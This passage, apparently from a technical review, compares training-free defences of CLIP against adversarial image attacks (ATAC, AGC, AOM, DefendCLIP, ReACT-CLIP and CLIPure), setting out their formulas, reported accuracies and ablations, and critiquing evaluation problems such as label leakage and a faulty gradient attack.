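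The settings may also have differed between the two tests. ATAC's average clean accuracy is 61.4% in the 1/255 table and 60.2% in the 4/255 table, although clean images don't depend on the attacker's budget. A stricter gate in the 1/255 test would explain its higher clean accuracy and some of its lower robustness.

### Which transformations ATAC can use

ATAC depends far more on the choice of views than on the step length. *ATAC* compares five sets of views on 1,600 images from each of five datasets, with attacks at 4/255.

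| Views | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, rotations of ±15° and ±30° (default) | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Flip, rotations of +15°, −20°, −25° and +30° | 64.8 | 76.7 |
| Flips and rotations, each applied at random | 65.2 | 33.1 |
| Five random changes of colour and brightness | 65.0 | 2.7 |
| Two flips and eight rotations | 65.3 | 66.4 |

Changing the colours gives almost no protection. The paper links this to earlier findings that colour changes disturb CLIP's embeddings more than flips and rotations do. A simpler explanation is that colour changes leave every part of the perturbation where the attacker put it, so the attack still works and the embedding does not shift back.

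The random set applies each change with a probability of one half, so some copies may be identical to the original. *ATAC* suggests that these transformations are too weak. The gate could also be part of the problem, because an identical copy has no shift. If the program counts that copy's cosine similarity as zero, one such copy among five limits $C$ to 0.8, and ATAC does not correct the image.

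Adding more views also lowers robust accuracy, by about 10 points. This may be because $C$ falls as the number of views rises, even when the shifts agree equally well. A $\kappa$ of 0.65 gives a score of 0.85 with five views but only 0.83 with ten. Keeping the threshold at 0.85 therefore makes the gate stricter, which would also explain why clean accuracy rises slightly. A defender who changes the number of views should retune the threshold.

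### How AGC chose its transformation

AGC, from May 2026, transforms images only with random perspective warps. Li and colleagues had found that plain averaging over warps already beats R-TPT, and wanted to know why warps work better than other transformations.

They measured how well each one points towards the correct class. For an image with true class $y$, the margin is

$$M(z) = z \cdot t_y - \max_{j \ne y}\, z \cdot t_j$$

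It is positive when CLIP's answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Let $u$ be the direction, of length one, in which the embedding starts to move when it heads towards a view. The margin then changes at the rate

$$u \cdot t_y - u \cdot t_{j^*}$$

where $j^*$ is the wrong class with the highest similarity.

For the attacked cat picture, the margin is 0.96 − 1 = −0.04. The margin rises by 0.28 per radian as the embedding turns towards "cat", in the direction (0.8, −0.6). The embedding must turn by about 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees, for CLIP to classify the picture as "cat".

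Li and colleagues computed this rate for many types of transformation. For random transformations, they averaged over weak, medium and strong versions. Types with a higher rate also gave higher robust accuracy on all three encoders they studied, and perspective warps scored highest. The calculation needs the true labels, but they used it only to choose the transformation, and AGC doesn't compute the margin when it classifies an image.

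The correlation is not very surprising, since a view that lies in the direction of the correct class is more likely to get the correct label. The two quantities still differ, because the rate leaves out how far the view moves. Because the attacks used the true label, the test selects the transformation that best reverses attacks of this kind, and a different one might work best against another kind of attack.

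### Moving along the sphere

AGC encodes 32 random warps of the received image and averages their embeddings. It rescales the average to length one, which gives the anchor:

$$a = \frac{\sum_i z_i}{\left\|\sum_i z_i\right\|}$$

ATAC moves the embedding along a straight line, which leaves the sphere, and then rescales it. AGC follows the surface of the sphere instead. The shortest path between two points there is an arc of a great circle, called a geodesic, like the route of a long-haul flight. Its length is the angle between the two embeddings:

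$$\theta = \arccos(z \cdot a)$$

To find the starting direction, AGC removes the part of $a$ that points along $z$ and rescales what is left:

$$u = \frac{a - (a \cdot z)z}{\|a - (a \cdot z)z\|}$$

The corrected embedding is

$$z' = \cos(\beta\theta)\, z + \sin(\beta\theta)\, u$$

Since $z$ and $u$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $z'$ is also a unit vector for every $\beta$. The embedding stays where it is at $\beta = 0$, reaches the anchor at $\beta = 1$, and continues along the same arc for larger $\beta$.

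### How AGC sets the step

AGC has no gate. It moves every image and computes $\beta$ from two measurements. The deviation is the average distance of the received embedding from its views, and the reliability is the average agreement between the views:

$$\mathrm{dev} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(1 - z_i \cdot z\right), \qquad \mathrm{rel} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} z_i \cdot z_j$$

AGC limits the deviation to between 0 and 1 and replaces rel with (rel + 1)/2, so that it also lies between 0 and 1. The step is then

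$$\beta = 0.45 + (2.25 - 0.45)\;\mathrm{dev}^{0.9}\;\mathrm{rel}$$

AGC takes a larger step when the original image's embedding is far from those of its transformed copies but the copies' embeddings are close to one another, because this pattern suggests an attack.

Suppose the views of each of two images have an average pairwise similarity of 0.8, which rescales to a reliability of 0.9. The first image lies close to its views, as a clean image should, and the second lies far from its views.

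| | Image close to its views | Image far from its views |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Step $\beta$ | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Angle to the anchor | 18.8° | 56.2° |
| Angle moved | 14.0° | 74.0° |

AGC moves the first image's embedding only part of the way to its anchor, and the second's about 18 degrees past its anchor. The two values of $\beta$ differ by less than a factor of two, but the second embedding moves five times as far because its anchor is also farther away. Even a constant $\beta$ would therefore move attacked images farther than clean ones.

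With 32 views at this level of agreement, the deviation is smallest, at about 0.10, when the received embedding coincides with the anchor. The formula then gives a $\beta$ of 0.66, but the embedding has no distance left to move. At this level of agreement, AGC starts to overshoot the anchor once the deviation exceeds 0.30.

The agreement between views has a weaker effect because rescaling narrows its range. If the average similarity between views halved from 0.8 to 0.4, the second image's step would fall only from 1.32 to 1.13. AGC therefore shortens the step only a little when low agreement suggests an unreliable anchor, and deviation largely determines the step.

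### AGC's results

Li and colleagues tested AGC on eight datasets against 100-step PGD at 4/255. Their plain average uses the same type and number of warps as AGC, so comparing the two shows what AGC gains by correcting the embedding.

| Encoder | Undefended CLIP, clean (%) | AGC, clean (%) | Plain average, robust (%) | AGC, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.4 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
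| ViT-B/16 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 42.7 | 91.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 52.9 | 93.4 |

The correction adds 40 to 49 points and requires one extra forward pass to encode the original image. AGC's clean accuracy is also about one point higher than the plain average's, because clean images usually stay closer to their original embedding.

With ResNet-50 at 1/255, AGC's robust accuracy is 70.6%, compared with 46.2% for TTP and 45.2% for R-TPT. This lead is smaller than on the ViT encoders, but the encoder and the perturbation budget both differ, so either could explain the smaller lead.

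On the two ViT-B encoders, all of the average loss in clean accuracy comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy falls from 35.8% to 30.0% on ViT-B/32 and from 42.2% to 36.0% on ViT-B/16. Warping a satellite picture probably changes its embedding a lot even without an attack, and AGC cannot distinguish this change from one caused by an attack. On the other seven datasets, gains and losses cancel out. For example, clean accuracy on StanfordCars rises from 60.1% to 62.2% with ViT-B/32, probably because a small step towards the average of several views has some of the benefit of an ensemble.

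AGC scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones for every dataset and every encoder, including ResNet-50. The gap is largest on EuroSAT, where AGC with ViT-B/32 correctly classifies 93.4% of the attacked satellite images and 30.0% of the clean ones.

### AGC's settings

AGC has more hyperparameters than ATAC. Li and colleagues tried values from 0 to 3 for each end of the step range on Caltech101, Pets and UCF101. The average of clean and robust accuracy was highest when the lower end was between 0.3 and 0.6 and the upper end was between 2.1 and 2.6.

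These three datasets are also among the eight in the main results, which could make the results look better than they would on new data. The effect is unlikely to be large, because AGC averages 87.5% robust accuracy with ViT-B/16 on the five datasets outside the search, compared with 30.0% for TTP.

The exponent of 0.9 is a compromise too. On Caltech101, robust accuracy was highest at about 0.7 and clean accuracy at about 0.9. The number of views had little effect on either accuracy, so a defender could probably use fewer than 32.

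AGC's robust accuracy fell clearly when Li and colleagues gradually added random crops, centre crops, rotations, resized crops and flips to the warps, keeping the total at 64 views. Clean accuracy stayed about the same. They think different types of transformation pull the embedding in different directions, which makes the correction less precise.

DBD, by contrast, benefits from mixing transformations. It makes 31 copies using random crops, reduced colour depth, JPEG compression, noise and blur, and keeps the 16 views on which CLIP is most certain. When Liu and colleagues tested each type alone, without a gate, random crops reached 91.2% robust accuracy and 53.0% clean accuracy. Using all types together raised these to 92.1% and 58.9%.

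The two results may be compatible, because the defences set their steps differently. DBD moves every image it classifies as attacked by 2.5 times the distance to the average view. In AGC, a mild transformation such as a flip can lower the average deviation, which brings the anchor closer and reduces $\beta$, and both changes make the embedding move less. Unlike AGC, DBD also discards uncertain views. Neither paper tests these explanations, but the finding that one type of transformation is best may apply only to AGC's way of choosing the step.

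### A gate or a graded step

ATAC and AGC have seven datasets in common. On ViT-B/32 at 4/255, their averages are:

| Defence | Forward passes | PGD steps | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 6 | 10 | −2.2 | 74.8 |
| AGC | 33 | 100 | −0.7 | 81.6 |

AGC is ahead on both measures, but ATAC needs less than a fifth of the forward passes and does better on Flowers102 (85.7% against 71.5%) and DTD (76.1% against 71.2%). The papers ran separate tests with different attacks, so small differences between the two defences mean little.

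The main advantage of a graded step is that mistakes do less harm. ATAC applies the full correction to a clean image it wrongly flags and no correction to an attacked image it misses. AGC moves the embedding of a clean image with a slightly high deviation only slightly too far, so CLIP may still classify the image correctly.

AGC's experiments with a constant $\beta$ on Caltech101 support grading the step. One constant gave the best clean accuracy, 92.4%, and a different one gave the best robust accuracy, 99.1%. The graded step came close to both, with 92.2% clean and 97.9% robust accuracy.

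*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) measured how far a random transformation moves an image's embedding on ImageNet. The average distance rose steadily with the attacker's budget, so it gives information about the strength of an attack as well as its presence. The paper's defence, MAC, uses this distance to scale the counterattack on each view. MAC improves on TTC but still uses gradient steps through the image encoder.

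On Caltech101, strengthening the attack from one PGD step at 1/255 to 100 steps at 4/255 cut TTC's accuracy from 78.8% to 26.3%, but MAC's only from 82.0% to 80.6%. Kim and Um attribute part of TTC's failure to its all-or-nothing gate. MAC's response is graded, but MAC also averages over several views, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of grading.

A gate also matters less when the step is shorter. Without its gate, DBD's clean accuracy is 58.9%, less than two points below undefended CLIP. Adding the gate raises clean accuracy to 61.2% and lowers robust accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.7%. For images that pass, DBD uses the average of the views instead of the original embedding, which gives a small ensemble benefit.

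ATAC depends much more on its gate, probably partly because it takes a long step and uses few views. *ATAC* varied the threshold and the step separately, so it did not test whether a multiplier of 2 or 3 would make a lower threshold safe.

The step length is easier to get wrong in AGC than in ATAC. ATAC moves the embedding along a straight line, which can turn it only a little beyond a right angle, however large the multiplier. AGC's arc has no such limit. With an anchor 56 degrees away, a $\beta$ of 3 would turn the embedding by 168 degrees, almost to the opposite side of the sphere. AGC is therefore sensitive to the range of its steps, instead of to the threshold and choice of views that affect ATAC.

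## Moving the embedding with the help of random noise: AOM, DefendCLIP and ReACT-CLIP

A defender can also find which way to move the embedding by adding random noise to copies of the image, instead of rotating or warping them. Noise about as large as the attack barely helps, as tests of TTC showed, but much stronger noise breaks up the attacker's pattern. AOM uses strong noise to build an anchor and corrects every image. DefendCLIP adds a gate to protect clean images, and ReACT-CLIP also chooses the amount of noise for each image.

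### AOM: an anchor made from noisy copies

*On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that Gaussian noise alone makes CLIP much more robust. Each pixel value has a random number added to it, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 levels, or about six times an attack budget of 4/255.

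AOM stands for anchor-guided one-step linear movement. It encodes $M$ noisy copies of the received image, averages their embeddings $z_i$ into an anchor $a$, and moves the received embedding $z$ along the line towards it:

$$a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i, \qquad z' = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\, a = z + \alpha(a - z)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, CLIP classifies the anchor, which is a plain average over noisy copies. With $\alpha$ above 1, the embedding moves past the anchor. ATAC later used the same rule with rotated copies and a much longer step, $\alpha = 7$. Tong and colleagues report an average gain of 9.77% in robust accuracy across 16 datasets. They call AOM "truly zero-shot" because, unlike adversarial fine-tuning, it does not train the model on any dataset.

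The noise scale $\sigma$ and the step length $\alpha$ have different effects. Suppose, as before, that an attack moved the clean embedding $c$ by a displacement $d$, and that the noisy copies keep a fraction $\rho$ of it. The noise also adds a displacement $n$ of its own, because CLIP embeds a grainy photograph differently from a sharp one, and averaging removes only the part that varies from copy to copy. The anchor is then about $c + \rho d + n$, and the corrected embedding is

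$$z' \approx c + \left[1 - \alpha(1-\rho)\right] d + \alpha n$$

Stronger noise removes more of the attack (a smaller $\rho$) but adds more distortion (a larger $n$). A longer step (a larger $\alpha$) multiplies both effects. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the noise has to remove 83% of the attack's displacement for the correction to cancel it completely. With $\alpha = 2$, it has to remove only half, so weaker noise is enough. On a clean image $d$ is zero, and the correction adds only the distortion $\alpha n$.

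In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran AOM with three step lengths on eight datasets, using ten copies and a $\sigma$ of 0.12. Their encoder was a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B instead of OpenAI's images, and the attack was 100-step PGD at 4/255. They also tested AOM with a gate, which encodes one extra noisy copy and allows the correction only if the embedding moves far enough.

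| Step length $\alpha$ | Clean, no gate (%) | Robust, no gate (%) | Clean, with gate (%) | Robust, with gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 73.3 | 57.9 |
| 1.2 | 57.5 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 69.8 |
| 1.4 | 53.9 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The undefended encoder classifies 76.1% of the clean images correctly and almost none of the attacked ones. Without a gate, AOM at $\alpha = 1.4$ lowers clean accuracy by 22 points. The gate exempts about 90% of clean images from the correction, which recovers most of that loss and lowers robust accuracy by only about one point.

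Classifying a single noisy copy directly gave 60.4% robust accuracy in the same tests, so averaging ten copies added nothing at $\alpha = 1$. AOM's advantage over plain noise therefore came from moving the embedding past the anchor. Averaging should matter more for longer steps, because $\alpha$ also multiplies any random error in the anchor.

Uniform noise of up to 48/255 gave almost the same results as Gaussian noise, with 73.9% robust accuracy and 55.2% clean accuracy at $\alpha = 1.4$. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 28 levels, close to the 31 levels of Gaussian noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.12, so the amount of noise seems to matter more than its distribution.

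### DefendCLIP: comparing weak noise with strong noise

In 2026, Brahma and Biswas, in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, combined AOM's correction with a gate. Their defence, DefendCLIP, encodes one copy of the image with weak noise and another with stronger noise. It measures how far each copy's embedding lies from the received one, which gives two drifts, $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$. The gate uses the relative increase between them:

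$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

If $r$ exceeds a threshold, DefendCLIP applies the correction. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged.

An attack can raise $r$ in two ways. The embedding of an attacked image drifts unusually little under weak noise, which Xing and colleagues call false stability, and this makes the denominator small. Strong noise partly destroys the attack, so the embedding also moves back towards its clean position, which makes the numerator large. FPT-Noise only subtracts one drift from the other, while DefendCLIP also divides by the weak-noise drift, which gives more weight to false stability.

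*Beyond False Stability* found this switch from unusually low to unusually high drift with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to colour and geometry. The switch largely disappeared in FARE and another adversarially trained model, so this kind of gate would not work on them.

Brahma and Biswas tested DefendCLIP on 15 datasets against ten-step PGD at 4/255. Robust accuracy averaged 48.7%, compared with 21.5% for TTC. Clean accuracy averaged 60.9%, compared with 60.1% for TTC and 64.4% for undefended CLIP. Their claim that robustness improved on every dataset is true relative to undefended CLIP but not relative to TTC, which scored 47.4% on PCAM against DefendCLIP's 36.2%.

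Much of DefendCLIP's loss in clean accuracy comes from two datasets, Food101, where accuracy falls from 83.9% to 72.7%, and EuroSAT, where it falls from 42.6% to 31.1%. As with ATAC's gate, a higher threshold protects more clean images but misses more attacks. Brahma and Biswas found this trade-off on all the datasets.

They also varied the number of noisy copies in the anchor. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.5% with one copy to 53.7% with ten, but only to 54.3% with twenty. Using more than ten copies also had little benefit on the other five datasets in this experiment.

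### Why a fixed amount of noise fails

DefendCLIP decides whether to correct an image, but it uses the same noise scale and step length against every attack. Malik and colleagues developed ReACT-CLIP (August 2026) after finding that the best noise scale $\sigma$ depends on the attacker's budget. With the step length fixed, small values of $\sigma$ worked best against weak attacks and larger ones against strong attacks. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\sigma$ increased.

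A defender doesn't know the budget of an incoming attack (the limit on its pixel changes), or whether there is an attack at all. TTC has a similar problem with its number of gradient steps. Even attacks with the same budget can move one embedding much further than another.

DefendCLIP's results on two datasets show how a gate and a fixed correction fail under different attacks. Malik and colleagues re-ran DefendCLIP on ViT-B/32 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1.2$ against ten-step PGD.

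| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | StanfordCars, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49.1 | 40.6 |
| 4/255 | 70.1 | 25.0 |
| 8/255 | 54.2 | 4.9 |
| 16/255 | 27.7 | 3.5 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy first rises with attack strength because a gate based on $r$ alone detects only 70% of the attacked images at 1/255 but nearly all of them at 4/255. On StanfordCars, the gate already detects 96% at 1/255, so accuracy falls from the start as the fixed correction becomes too weak for stronger attacks. At 16/255, the gate detects essentially every attacked image on both datasets, but most of the corrected images are still misclassified.

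### How ReACT-CLIP chooses the noise

ReACT-CLIP uses $r$ both to decide whether to act and to set the noise scale. It measures the two drifts with Gaussian noise of 0.02 and 0.05. Their relative difference rose with the attack budget on all 12 datasets. Neither drift alone reliably indicates attack strength, because the weak-noise drift often falls as the budget grows and the strong-noise drift can level off.

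The noise scale for the anchor is then

$$\sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r$$

Malik and colleagues obtained the two constants from Caltech256, a dataset of images of everyday objects. They attacked the images with ten-step PGD at budgets of 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. For each budget, they calculated the average $r$ and searched for the noise scale that gave the highest accuracy after correction. They then fitted a straight line to the four points and used that line for every dataset and attack.

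The line has no upper limit, so a larger $r$ always gives more noise. Two curves fitted to the same four points gave similar accuracy, which suggests that the exact shape is not critical. At the same budget, 100-step PGD produced a larger $r$ than ten-step PGD. This supports treating $r$ as a measure of how much correction an image needs rather than as an estimate of the attacker's budget.

Clean images and weakly attacked ones still have similar values of $r$, so the gate adds a second measurement. ReACT-CLIP makes one mildly altered copy of the image, with a small geometric change, blur, noise and a change of colour. Let $p$ be CLIP's prediction for the image, $q$ its prediction for the copy, and $m$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the predictions differ:

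$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is zero when the predictions are identical. ReACT-CLIP corrects the image if $r + J$ is at least 0.7.

Suppose a strongly attacked image has a drift of 0.20 under weak noise and 0.50 under strong noise. Then $r = (0.50 - 0.20)/0.20 = 1.5$, and the noise scale is $0.03 + 0.042 \times 1.5 = 0.093$. The table compares this image with a clean one and a weakly attacked one. CLIP's predictions for the weakly attacked image are the same as in the earlier R-TPT example (98% "dog" for the original and 80% "cat" for the altered copy), so $J = 0.378$.

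| | Clean | Weakly attacked | Strongly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift under weak noise | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Drift under strong noise | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| $r$ | 0.200 | 0.333 | 1.500 |
| Noise scale $\sigma$ | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| $J$ | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.100 |
| $r + J$ | 0.220 | 0.711 | 1.600 |
| Decision | Leave unchanged | Correct | Correct |

With the threshold of 0.35 used in the re-run, DefendCLIP would miss the weakly attacked image because its $r$ is only 0.333. ReACT-CLIP catches it because the prediction changes so much. But with natural logarithms, $J$ cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693, so a change of prediction can never trigger the correction unless drift also increases.

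On most datasets, $J$ was highest for attacks at 1/255 or 4/255 and levelled off or fell for stronger ones. Stronger attacks probably still work after the mild changes to the copy, so CLIP keeps giving the same wrong answer. At those strengths, $r$ is large enough to open the gate by itself.

If an image fails the test, ReACT-CLIP builds an anchor from ten noisy copies of it and applies AOM's formula with $\alpha = 2$. The method needs 14 forward passes per image and no backward pass.

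### Results across attack budgets

Malik and colleagues compared ReACT-CLIP with earlier defences on 12 datasets, using ViT-B/32 and ten-step PGD. They kept each defence's settings the same at every budget.

| Defence | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
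| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 |
| DefendCLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 |

ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy varies by at most three points across perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, although the calibration stopped at 16/255. At 4/255 and above, it is the most robust defence in the comparison on all 12 datasets. At 1/255, it leads AOM by only 2.6 points, and other defences beat it on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, SS-TPT reaches 73.7% and ReACT-CLIP 71.9%.

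The largest leads are at perturbation budgets where a person could easily see the change to the image. They matter for systems that classify images without human review, but less against an attacker who needs the image to look normal. The AOM figures come from DefendCLIP's code with the gate switched off, so they may not exactly match those from the original AOM code.

ReACT-CLIP lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points on average. The largest losses are 2.3 points on StanfordCars and 2.2 on Food101. On ImageNet and four of its variants, its clean accuracy averages 45.8%, compared with 50.7% for SS-TPT. Its robust accuracy on these five datasets stays between 41.3% and 43.0% for perturbation sizes from 1/255 to 16/255.

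### Which parts of ReACT-CLIP matter

In the main ablation, Malik and colleagues replace DefendCLIP's fixed noise scale with ReACT-CLIP's variable one. Robust accuracy at 16/255 rises from 10.6% to 60.5%, and they attribute the whole gain to choosing the noise for each image. But they also change the step length from 1.2 to 2. Results in their appendix help to separate the effects of the two changes.

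| Noise scale | Step length $\alpha$ | Gate | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1.2 | $r$ | 62.7 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Chosen per image | 1.2 | $r + J$ | 66.0 | 50.3 | 40.2 |
| Chosen per image | 2.0 | $r$ | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| Chosen per image | 2.0 | $r + J$ | 65.4 | 58.5 | 59.8 |

At 16/255, choosing the noise per image accounts for about 30 points of the gain and the longer step for about 20. The gate also changes between the first two rows, but this change makes little difference at this budget. At 1/255, the longer step adds more than the variable noise. The ablation has no row with fixed noise and a step length of 2, so some of ReACT-CLIP's lead over AOM and DefendCLIP may come from their short steps.

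Adding $J$ to the gate mainly helps with clean images and weak attacks. Among images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, the share of clean ones left unchanged rises from 74.2% to 95.4%, and on Pets from 32.5% to 87.4%. The share of attacks caught at 1/255 rises from 85.2% to 93.2%. At higher budgets, both versions of the gate catch nearly all attacks.

Raising the gate's threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 increased clean accuracy from 63.3% to 66.3% but lowered robust accuracy at 1/255 from 60.6% to 53.3%. It hardly changed accuracy under stronger attacks. The number of noisy copies mattered less, since three copies gave most of the benefit of ten.

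### How the true label inflates robust accuracy

ReACT-CLIP's 60% is not directly comparable with the 81% for ATAC and 83% for AGC, obtained with the same encoder at 4/255, because the tests differ. Malik and colleagues attacked only images that undefended CLIP classified correctly, and left the others unchanged. Since CLIP's clean accuracy is 66.5%, a robust accuracy of 60% means that ReACT-CLIP preserves or restores about nine in ten of the correct answers.

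They chose this test because an attack based on the true label can help a defence correctly classify images that CLIP misclassified even before the attack. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage, and their experiments provide direct evidence for it. As suggested earlier, it may also explain the high scores of CSR, ATAC and AGC.

They pooled the 12 datasets and attacked all of the roughly 143,000 images. CLIP misclassifies about a third of the images before any attack. With the settings that produced the most leakage, AOM's correction gave the right label to about two thirds of these misclassified images after the attack. When they applied the correction to the same images without attacking them first, it fixed almost none.

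Leakage also makes longer steps score higher. With $\alpha = 2.4$ and the best noise scale for each budget, accuracy on attacked images reached 85.3% at 16/255, although undefended CLIP classifies only 66.5% of the clean images correctly. When Malik and colleagues counted only images that CLIP had originally classified correctly, no setting exceeded 66.5%.

At DefendCLIP's published settings, leakage adds 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255 and less at higher budgets. It has the largest effect on datasets where CLIP does badly. On EuroSAT at 4/255, Brahma and Biswas report 37.9% robust accuracy for DefendCLIP, but the re-run that attacked only correctly classified images gives 19.9%.

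AOM still gets some help from the true label in the stricter test. It correctly classifies 55.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.3% of the images after an attack at 4/255. The images that CLIP had misclassified are identical in both runs, so the 19-point gap must come from images that CLIP had classified correctly. AOM misclassifies the clean version of many of these but correctly classifies the attacked version, presumably because the attack again reveals the direction of the true class.

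ReACT-CLIP uses the same kind of correction with a longer step, so part of its robustness may also depend on this help. Its results can't show how much, because its gate leaves most clean images uncorrected.

### Calibration and the label "training-free"

ReACT-CLIP is training-free in that it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but Malik and colleagues derived two numbers in the defence from attacked images. To find the best noise scale for each budget, they needed CLIP's gradients to create the attacks and the true labels to measure accuracy. This departs slightly from the "truly zero-shot" standard set by Tong and colleagues, because the defence's behaviour depends partly on a dataset and a particular attack.

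Two constants can hold far less information about a dataset than a fine-tuned encoder can. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test datasets, but its inclusion does not explain the results. Without it, ReACT-CLIP's average robust accuracy is still between 57% and 60% at attack strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, and the average falls mainly because Caltech256 is easier than most of the other datasets. The steady results on ImageNet and its variants, which were not used for calibration, are stronger evidence that the line works on other kinds of images.

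Defences with fixed settings can depend on attacked images too. *Beyond False Stability* chose AOM's noise scale and the threshold of its own gate by comparing clean and robust accuracy, and selected the threshold on the same eight datasets as its main results. ReACT-CLIP's calibration, by contrast, is an explicit procedure that a defender can repeat for another model. Recalibration may be necessary, because Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP only on ViT-B/32, and the same noise could cause different drifts in another encoder.

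## Cleaning the embedding with text: CLIPure and COLA

ATAC, AGC and the noise-based defences use altered copies of the image to decide which way to move its embedding. A defender can also use CLIP's text embeddings, which an attack on the image doesn't change. CLIPure (February 2025) moves the image embedding towards the embedding of a text that names no class. COLA (October 2025) compares several views of the image with many descriptions of each class.

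### CLIPure: making the embedding more typical

Purification defences change an attacked input until it resembles ordinary data again. Most adjust the pixels to make the image more probable under a generative model, which requires running a large network many times. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the embedding instead.

Let $u$ be the image embedding and $b$ the embedding of a generic text, both of length one. The generic text is a prompt such as "a photo of a." with the class name left out, averaged over 80 wordings. CLIPure takes ten steps of the form

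$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla_u \log p(u), \qquad \eta = 30$$

and rescales $u$ to length one each time. The two versions of CLIPure estimate $\log p(u)$, the log-probability of the embedding, in different ways.

CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine similarity $u \cdot b$. Its gradient has a simple formula:

$$\nabla_u = b - (u \cdot b)\,u$$

This is the part of $b$ at right angles to $u$, so each step turns the embedding towards the generic text.

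CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion prior from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The prior is a network that produces image embeddings from text embeddings, and it works by predicting the noise in a noisy embedding. CLIPure-Diff mixes $u$ with random noise $n$ to get $u_s$, where $s$ is the noise level, and measures how well the prior recovers the noise:

$$\log p(u) \approx -\left\|\hat n(u_s, s, b) - n\right\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

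A small error suggests that the embedding is typical of real images. Zhang and colleagues use noise levels from 900 to 1,000, the noisiest part of the prior's range.

### Gradients that cost almost nothing

Both versions take gradients only with respect to the embedding, so the image encoder runs once and needs no backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues timed both versions and LM-EDM, a purification method that adjusts pixels, on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

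| Defence | What it changes | What the gradient passes through | Time relative to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | Embedding | One dot product | 1.14 |
| CLIPure-Diff | Embedding | Diffusion prior | 27.8 |
| LM-EDM | Pixels | Diffusion model for images | 694 |

Both CLIPure versions take the same number of gradient steps, but CLIPure-Cos adds 14% to CLIP's running time while the other version multiplies it by 28. The slowdown therefore comes from backpropagating through a large network, not from using gradients. Ten steps of CLIPure-Cos take tens of thousands of arithmetic operations, while one run of the image encoder takes billions. T-VSS needs little computation for the same reason.

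CLIPure-Cos therefore avoids the computation that makes gradient-based defences slow, a backward pass through an encoder. CLIPure-Diff avoids it too, but takes about as long to run as the defences that need it.

### The error in CLIPure's results

Zhang and colleagues originally reported very high robustness. They tested with 100 iterations of AutoAttack's APGD component and intended the attacker to take gradients through both the defence and CLIP.

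| Test | CLIP, clean (%) | Cos, clean (%) | Cos, robust (%) | Diff, clean (%) | Diff, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 65.0 |
| 13 datasets, 4/255 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 63.3 |

They have since added a correction explaining that these robust figures came from a faulty attack. An attacker has to differentiate through CLIPure's gradient steps, which requires second derivatives. The program did not keep the information needed to compute them, so the attack followed the wrong gradients. The original results already contained a sign of the problem, since CLIPure-Diff did slightly better on StanfordCars against perturbations of 4/255 (66.3%) than against smaller ones of 2/255 (65.9%).

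Zhang and colleagues then ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. At 8/255, CLIPure-Cos averages 3.6% accuracy over the 13 datasets, the same as undefended CLIP. CLIPure-Diff averages 59.9%, but falls to 0.1% against BPDA, an attack that replaces the hard-to-differentiate part of a defence with a simple approximation.

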